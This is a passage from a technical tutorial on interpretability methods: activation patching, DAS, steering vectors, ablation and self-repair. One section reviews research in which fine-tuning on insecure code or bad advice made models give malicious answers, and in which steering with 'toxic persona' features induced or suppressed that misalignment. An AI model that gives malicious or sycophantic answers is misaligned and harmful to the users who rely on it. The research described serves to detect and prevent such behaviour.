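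Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, like unit 1 in the toy network. The residual-stream direction's effect barely depended on the corresponding part. When Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, the logit difference fell even more. So the success of such a patch is not evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

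Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that unit 3 of the toy network would also fail the test in the table. The part of unit 3's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

However, this vector is shorter than the patching formula requires. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the output all the way to 5, although a footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The wider objection still holds, because the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it, and both candidates reduce to that direction.

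Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network is ambiguous, because describing its hidden layer with rotated axes makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent flip rate as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with rates of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. But several components contribute to the position signal, so patching one could affect the output without flipping many answers. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may just have forced one particular answer. The IOI experiment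 avoided this by testing on new names, objects, places and sentence frames.

The two groups largely agree about what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position, while a direction in the layer 8 residual stream flipped about 70 per cent of answers. The random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in the residual stream and to check a direction by more than its effect on the output. They recommend the residual stream because everything passed between layers at a given position goes through it.

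Patching the whole component is an easy check that would have exposed the problem in this case. It isn't conclusive, because two directions in a layer could have real effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is an unlikely explanation, since they expect to find misleading directions in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components.

### States that no input produces

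No input to the toy network could produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create off-distribution activations, even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that patching enough pairs this way will eventually produce a state outside the natural distribution, unless that distribution is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured unusually large shifts for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and DAS.

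Some of these shifts are harmless. Changing only unit 1 of the toy network moves its activations off-distribution but has no effect downstream. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a patch can create an unusual combination of values without affecting the network's behaviour. Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that leaves the final output unchanged could still mislead a researcher about an intermediate layer.

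A shift does matter if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network has a unit that computes $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. The unit is 0 for every natural example of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network then classifies the example as A only because of this unit, which plays no part in classifying real examples of A.

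The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1.25 to produce the answer C. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough, so a researcher who tests only weaker signals will miss the change.

Grant and colleagues propose keeping patched activations close to natural ones while training a DAS direction. For each patch, they average the natural activations from inputs that already have the intended properties. They then add a penalty for the distance between this average, $h_{CL}$, and the patched activation, $\hat h$:

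$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})\right).$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small $\epsilon$ reduced the shift without making the patches less successful. In a small synthetic network, training with only a version of the penalty cut the shift from 0.032 to 0.007 on the paper's measure, and the directions transferred better to classes left out of training. The penalty discourages harmless shifts as much as harmful ones and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also does not help with an ordinary patch of a whole head, which has no direction to train.

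Distance from natural activations poorly predicts which patches are misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off revealed which successful patches depended on them. Two common distance measures had an AUC of at most 0.62 for identifying these patches. On a task about gendered pronouns, the AUC was below 0.5 for every model, so patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

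Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They restrict each neuron in those layers to its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the network's preference for that answer disappears. This gave an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole layers with similar natural activations helped in only some of these cases.

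When the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Liu and Chen built these pathways to be usable, so the figures do not measure how often such pathways occur in ordinary networks.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30 per cent for subject-verb agreement in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The true rates could be higher, because this check misses pathways that keep every neuron within its range.

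## Adding a direction to the activations

Activation patching takes the new activation from a second input, and a suitable input is hard to find for open-ended behaviour such as writing in a sad tone. Steering requires only a direction, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the network generates text, then checks whether the text becomes sadder.

### Direction, layer and strength

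Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Steering replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Researchers usually do this at every token position. For $v$ they often take the average activation on one half of a contrast set minus the average on the other half, such as sad stories minus neutral ones. They also use the decoder vector of an SAE feature, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstructed activation when it is active.

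The interpretation of a successful steering test depends on the layer where the direction is added. Just before the output, adding a direction can directly raise the scores of words like "tears" and "grief". The text would then sound sad, but that would not show how the network represents sadness. In the first few layers, steering may work much like inserting a word into the prompt. Researchers often choose middle layers as a compromise.

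The strength has no natural unit, so researchers often express it relative to the typical length of $h$. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.4 times as long as $h$ turns $h$ by about 22 degrees. Comparing the strength with the feature's usual range also helps, because a strength far outside that range creates an off-distribution activation.

### Adding, subtracting and removing

If steering makes the text sad, the direction can produce sadness in that network. The network may still use something else when it writes a sad story without steering. To see why, add two units to the toy network that chooses between "is" and "are":

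$$m = 4\min(B, D) - 2 + 3C.$$

B is still 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. C is 0 on every ordinary sentence, and D is always 1, so the network behaves exactly as before.

| Unit | Singular, add 1 | Plural, subtract 1 | Plural, set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +2, are | −2, is | −2, is |
| C | +1, are | −1, is | +2, are |
| D | −2, is | −2, is | −2, is |

Steering with C works in both directions, but setting C to 0 changes nothing, which shows that the network doesn't rely on it in ordinary sentences. The network does need D to produce "are", but adding more D to a singular sentence has no effect.

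Subtracting a direction is a different test from removing it. Removal, as in amnesic probing, deletes whatever component the activations have along the direction, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Subtraction takes away a fixed amount even when the activations had no such component, so it doesn't test this dependence and can push the network into a state as unusual as the one that addition creates.

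### Strength and fluency

The effect of steering usually does not grow in proportion to its strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested persona traits at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

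*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers on 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 were coherent, and at strength 5 only 4. A researcher who tried only one strength could get a null result because the steering was too weak or because it had made the answers incoherent.

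Summarising the curve by its slope can also mislead. The fits in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reject a proportional, linear response, so the slope depends on the strengths used to measure it. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers still choose strengths by ad hoc tuning. Those who tune the strength separately for each direction should do so on the discovery set, because picking the best of ten strengths inflates the result as picking the best of ten features does.

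### Designing the test

A sound test of a "sadness" direction would include:

- **A range of strengths, including zero and negative ones.** If the text becomes sadder with both signs, the likely cause is the disturbance rather than the direction.
- **Several random directions of the same length.** These show what an arbitrary push of that size does.
- **Directions for unrelated concepts**, such as formality, built in the same way from the same number of examples. These are a stricter control than random directions.
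- **A measure of fluency**, such as how predictable the text is to another language model. The researcher can then compare directions at equal damage as well as at equal strength.
- **Raters who do not know the condition.** They should see the texts in shuffled order with no label. This applies to language models used as raters too, though garbled text may reveal the condition anyway.

Reported results should also count every prompt. If 250 of 313 answers are gibberish, a percentage based only on the 63 coherent ones describes a small and unusual sample.

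### From 44 prompts to ten persona features

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for features behind this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after fine-tuning.

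The correlational signal came from only 44 prompts, such as "I need money, and quick. Brainstorm 10 ideas." The researchers averaged each feature's activation over these prompts and calculated how much it had risen after fine-tuning, using nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength. For the most effective features, they then adjusted the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten features. The numbers in the table are ranks by increase in activation.

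| Feature | Misaligned answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | 57% |
| #89, sarcastic advice | 43% |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | 38% |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| #340, "what not to do" | 15% |
| #274, #401, #249, #269, #573 | 6–9% |

Without steering, the figure for GPT-4o was 0 per cent. Subtracting the same features made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also reports that subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

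The activation signal was useful but ranked the features poorly, so most of the selection depended on the causal test. None of the nine features with the largest increases in activation made the final ten, and a screen that kept only the top 100 would have found four of those ten.

Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the features and to score the steering. A rise from 0 to 57 per cent is too large to be luck, but the 6 per cent scores are more likely to be inflated by the winner's curse, because those features were chosen as the best of 1,000. When they ranked the features on examples from the fine-tuning data instead, eight of the ten were still in the top 1,000, so the shortlist did not depend entirely on the 44 prompts.

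The study had several good controls. Models fine-tuned on correct advice showed much smaller increases in feature #10, which perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The grader, another copy of GPT-4o, received only the question and the answer. Steering 990 other features in the same search had weaker effects, so not every feature makes GPT-4o malicious when steered. The researchers resampled refusals and incoherent, off-topic or satirical answers, so the percentages describe only the remaining answers.

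The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation and the success of subtracting it both suggest that the fine-tuned models work through this feature. Adding it to the original model also made the bad advice in the training data more predictable, which would explain why training strengthens it. But adding it reproduces only part of the behaviour. On a wider set of questions, it produced illegal recommendations 54 per cent of the time and no factual errors. The models trained on bad advice made factual errors 61 to 92 per cent of the time, so other features must account for those errors.

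### Opposite directions, different answers

A December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Adding the one that fell furthest, which is most active at the start of the assistant's reply, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But subtracting many of the best restoring features from the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment while these features protect against it. That is plausible, but the experiment used one fixed strength, and subtracting some of the features more strongly might have caused more misalignment.

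*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* tested removal for this behaviour by taking one direction from the difference in average activations and removing it from several other misaligned fine-tunes. Misalignment fell in all of them, compared with a baseline of removing a random vector. This is better evidence that the models use the direction than subtracting it could provide.

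The same work also shows that different steering directions can produce the same behaviour. The researchers trained a minimal adapter that causes misalignment by adding a single learned vector, scaled differently at each token. That vector was almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Successful steering with one direction therefore can't establish that it is the only misalignment direction.

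### Comparing with random features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the persona-feature analysis on four open models. From the 200 features whose activation rose or fell most in each fine-tuning domain, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or safety. They scored each steered model on 240 answers and used the steering strength that gave the most misalignment with at most 10 per cent incoherent answers.

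Steering with about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had made at most 35 per cent misaligned. A steering effect can therefore be larger than the natural effect it is supposed to explain, and its size does not measure how much of the natural effect passes through the feature.

For comparison, they steered 50 random features per model from the same pool.

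| Model | Chosen features, average | Random features, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

One misaligned answer in 240 is 0.42 per cent, so an average of 0.06 per cent means roughly one such answer for every seven random features. The comparison slightly favours the promising features, because they were tested at more strengths and so had more chances at a high score, but that could hardly produce a gap this wide.

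The random features had also passed the correlational screen, so a large shift in activation by itself was almost useless for predicting steering. Within the pool, the size of the shift did not correlate with the steering effect. Reading what the features respond to improved the selection. A feature's success at causing misalignment also did not predict its success at restoring alignment. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2, they failed to restore alignment across all the domains.

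Random controls matter most when the effect is small. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) transplanted a persona direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, and 2.83 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned. A figure that low would be hard to interpret without the random-direction control they ran. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a set of directions and treats a random set of the same size as a mandatory control.

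### Features that respond and features that produce

One reason activation is a poor guide to steering is that many features, like the "primary" feature described earlier, detect a concept without promoting it. To score the two roles, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words that a feature's decoder vector promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

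$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list, $r$ is that word's rank among all possible next words, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The "primary" feature, from layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature from layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Adding this feature at a suitable strength makes the model produce fluent sentences about hair.

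Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. About 60 per cent of features had an output score below 0.01. Discarding them raised the average number of promoted words in a short steered text from 0.5 or 0.6 to about 1, while discarding random features made no difference. Some of this gain is true by definition, because the output score and the test both count the same promoted words.

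A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text for fluency and for how well it expresses the concept and follows the instruction. The table gives the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering with SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeated, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

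Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares the bottom row with the top one. Compared with their unfiltered run, the gain is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly, which makes the remaining set easier. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with the features that had the top statistical scores was consistently suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by attribution instead, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could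 steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by difference in activation.

Their strongest feature raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also had the largest effect on a seemingly separate fault, the model agreeing with users when it shouldn't, which rose by 40 points. Text generated while steering with this feature was provocative and extreme in general. If they had measured only misalignment, they could easily have given the feature too narrow a name.

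### Variation between inputs

An average effect can hide inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect varied with the input, and that for some concepts spurious biases in the prompts contributed substantially to the variation. Steering often still worked when the prompts were reworded, but for several concepts it failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. Researchers should report the spread of effects and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, as well as the mean.

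*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two predictors of how well steering works. One is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each example. If these differences point in many directions, no single vector will work for every input.

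Agreement also determines how many examples a researcher needs. Suppose each difference consists of a shared direction plus independent noise, and let $c$ be the typical cosine between one difference and the shared direction. The average of $n$ differences then has a cosine with the shared direction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1 - c^2}{n c^2}}}.$$

| Agreement $c$ | 5 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
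|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

At an agreement of 0.5, 20 examples bring the vector within about 21 degrees of the shared direction, but at 0.1, 100 examples still leave it about 45 degrees away. Adding examples reduces noise but doesn't remove confounds, such as every sad story in the set being written in the first person.

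In a very small set, the examples seem to agree in direction more than they do, because each example's difference is included in the average it is compared with. Five unrelated differences of equal length would each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with their average; with a hundred, the similarity would be about 0.1. Comparing each difference with the average of the others removes this bias.

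## Redundant and interacting components

Most of the tests described so far change one component at a time. If two components can do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Suppose a network has an input X that is 0 or 1, two units A and B that both copy X, and an output Y that is 1 if either unit is 1 (A OR B). The table shows what happens when X is 1 and a researcher ablates units by setting them to 0.

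| Ablated | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If units A and B can each produce a behaviour without the other, ablating either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, just as ablating a unit with no connection to the output would. Ablating both removes the behaviour, which distinguishes a redundant pair from two unconnected units.

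*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper mainly about methods that find convincing explanations even in random networks, uses this example to show how several explanations can fit the same behaviour. The network could be said to work through A, through B or through both. For each explanation, keeping only the units it names and setting the rest to 0 gives Y = X on every input. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves two candidates, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

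Two more interventions identify the true structure. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, which rules out the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the claim that only A matters. Both are restoration tests, which detect OR arrangements that breaking a single component misses. This example is easy because we know the structure in advance. In a large network, a pathway may matter only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate the pathways is an open problem.

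### Causes that a counterfactual test misses

An ablation is a counterfactual test, because it shows whether the output would have been different without the component. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that such tests miss a cause whenever something else would have produced the same effect. One case is overdetermination, where several causes operate and each would have been enough. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and break it, it would still have broken if only one had hit it. Another is preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. If the first stone breaks the window and the second flies through the gap, the first stone is the cause, but the window would still have broken without it.

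The A OR B network is a case of overdetermination. A backup component that becomes active only when the main one fails is a case of preemption, and it is harder to find because it does nothing in ordinary runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score calculated from these quantities in the intact network can distinguish the two.

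### Self-repair in language models

The backup name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit were an early example of this behaviour in a language model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word when all later layers stay fixed. The ablation effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need.

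In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated: they normally lower the logit of the most likely word, but lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer raising it. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produces backup components.

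Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on general text, using the definition

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between words. For some words it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

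Some self-repair, possibly 30 per cent, does not involve a backup component at all. Before producing its output, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and the remaining contributions grow. If nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

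For example, suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The replacement value also affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where it contributed most, resample ablation reduced the divisor 91 per cent of the time and zero ablation did so every time.

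Gong and colleagues separated this rescaling from true backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response helped maintain the behaviour. Holding the divisors fixed preserved about 80 per cent of the growth in the backups' importance, so rescaling explains little of it.

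### Intervening on neither, either and both

To detect redundancy between two components, a researcher needs four measurements of the behaviour: with no intervention ($m_0$), with A ablated ($m_A$), with B ablated ($m_B$), and with both ablated ($m_{AB}$). Statisticians call this a factorial design. The interaction is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each one separately:

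$$I = (m_0 - m_{AB}) - (m_0 - m_A) - (m_0 - m_B) = m_A + m_B - m_{AB} - m_0.$$

The table gives made-up logit differences for three kinds of relationship.

| Relationship | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | +1.6 |
| A works only through B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

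A positive interaction is a sign of redundancy. In the A OR B network with X = 1, for example, the interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1. The interaction is negative when the components belong to the same chain, because once one is ablated, ablating the other has little further effect.

The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two components each contribute 3 to a total logit difference of 6. They don't interact on that scale. But in a choice between two words, the probability of the right answer is 0.998 with both components, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither, which gives an interaction of +0.41. The components look redundant only because the probability can hardly rise once one of them is present. Logit differences avoid this particular problem.

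In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing activations with those from three-name sentences. Ablating backup head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 when the name movers had already been ablated, an interaction of +0.26. Ablating head 11.2 raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network but lowered it by 0.24 without the name movers, so the head changed from harmful to helpful.

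Three other heads on the published list of backups had almost no interaction with the name movers (at most 0.02 in size). They contributed about the same amount whether or not the name movers were working, so on this measure they are not backups. By contrast, all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a head that supplies it with information had negative interactions, as expected for heads in a chain.

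The same calculation works for groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The other heads help while the circuit is intact, but push the network towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

### Deciding which combinations to test

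GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially, so researchers can't test every combination. Comparing the effect of restoring a component with the effect of breaking it takes little compute and can hint at interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring name mover 9.9 in a three-name sentence raised the logit difference by 2.58, while breaking the head in an ordinary sentence lowered it by only 0.29. They show that the gap between these effects is an interaction between the head and everything that reaches the output without passing through it.

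Both rankings miss important heads. Head 9.9 ranked first by restoration but twelfth when heads were broken one at a time. Restoration assigned almost no importance to the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, whose signals are useless unless the later heads are also processing a sentence with a repeated name. Across all heads, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

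When the corrupted sentences simply swapped the names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the interaction between a component and its bypass, meaning the routes around it:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two inputs, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the output measure. The interaction is therefore small if the inputs produce similar activations or if the later layers respond almost linearly. They suggest that this is why Vig and colleagues found direct and indirect effects that roughly added up to the total. This can't fully explain the result, since the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60 on the gender-bias task.

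A large gap shows that a head interacts with other components but doesn't identify which ones. If the main components are already known, Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, can search for their backups. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining component, both with the main components present and with them removed, and ranks the remaining components by how much the effect grows when the main ones are removed. This takes two runs per component on each input, instead of a test of every possible group of components.

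Given the three name movers, this ranking identified the eight published backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution score from the intact network. Removing three other heads that caused similar damage gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right components. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker, because although the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

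### What single-site patching leaves open

Kadu and colleagues calculated which interactions remain undetectable when researchers patch one component at a time. Suppose component A feeds into component B, their activations are single numbers $a$ and $b$, and the connection is affine, so $b = ma + c$. When researchers patch A, B recomputes and the pair $(a, b)$ stays on this line. When they patch B, A keeps its clean value $a_0$, so the pair lies on the line $a = a_0$. However many single-component patches they try, every pair lies on one of these two lines.

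Take $a_0 = 0$ and $b = 2a$, and compare two possible formulas for the output.

| Patch | a | b | Output if y = b | Output if y = b + a(b − 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 1, B recomputes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B set to 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A set to 1 and B set to 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Only the joint patch distinguishes the formulas. In general, the term $g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero on both lines, so adding any multiple of it to an explanation does not change any single-site prediction.

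Kadu and colleagues counted such terms among cubic polynomials. A cubic in $a$ and $b$ has 10 coefficients, and three independent cubics, $g$, $ag$ and $bg$, are zero on both lines. Single-site patching therefore misses 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30 per cent. With five components, a cubic has 56 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine only 16 combinations of them, one for the shared clean state and three for each component. It misses the other 40 dimensions, or 71.4 per cent.

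These percentages describe the range of explanations consistent with the data. They don't measure how often researchers reach a wrong conclusion, because a real network may contain none of the missed terms. They apply only to affine connections. If the connection is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial term is completely invisible.

In trained networks, single-site patching provided some evidence about interactions, but it was weak. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with two attention layers as the sites. They used the connection between the layers to predict which interaction single-site patching would barely detect. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of that interaction was over ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching, so its typical size was more than three times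 larger. They chose this analysis after looking at the data, and it shows only how visible such an interaction would be, not whether the networks have one.

### Reusing an effect measured on its own

Circuit explanations often assume that a head's effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Kadu and colleagues test this with a four-point contrast:

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

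$Y(u,v)$ is the logit difference when A outputs $u$ and B outputs $v$, and 0 stands for a component's clean output. $T$ is the factorial interaction with the opposite sign, applied to patches. If $T$ is zero, changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Computing $T$ requires two runs that single-site patching leaves out. One replaces both outputs, and the other replaces A's output while holding B at its clean output. An ordinary patch to A can't replace the second run because it lets B recompute.

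They applied the test to the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the typical size of the contrast $T$ was 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect. This supports reusing single-site effects on this connection, though the error could be larger for individual combinations. In the median run, the largest contrast was 17.4 per cent of the typical effect.

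In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts from eight templates, all eight templates met both criteria for a small interaction. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error. Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict $T$ by fitting a cubic polynomial to the single-site data. The polynomial's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that $T$ is zero, so the fit could not replace the two extra runs.

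In the published circuit, S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, and therefore what they output. The four-point test excludes this effect because it fixes the name mover's output, so it shows only that the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs almost additively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute and found much larger interactions in the same circuit. The two results are compatible if most of the interaction comes from heads responding to one another.

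### When patching and ablation disagree

A patch can change the answer even if no single ablation does, and even if the components don't interact. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a network whose components add independent contributions to a score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, whereas ablating it removes only its contribution on the current input, so either change can be larger.

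In one version of Khemais's example, the network outputs "yes" if its score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The score starts at 0.5, and each of three components adds −0.5 on the current input and +1 on the source input for the patch.

| Intervention | Score | Answer |
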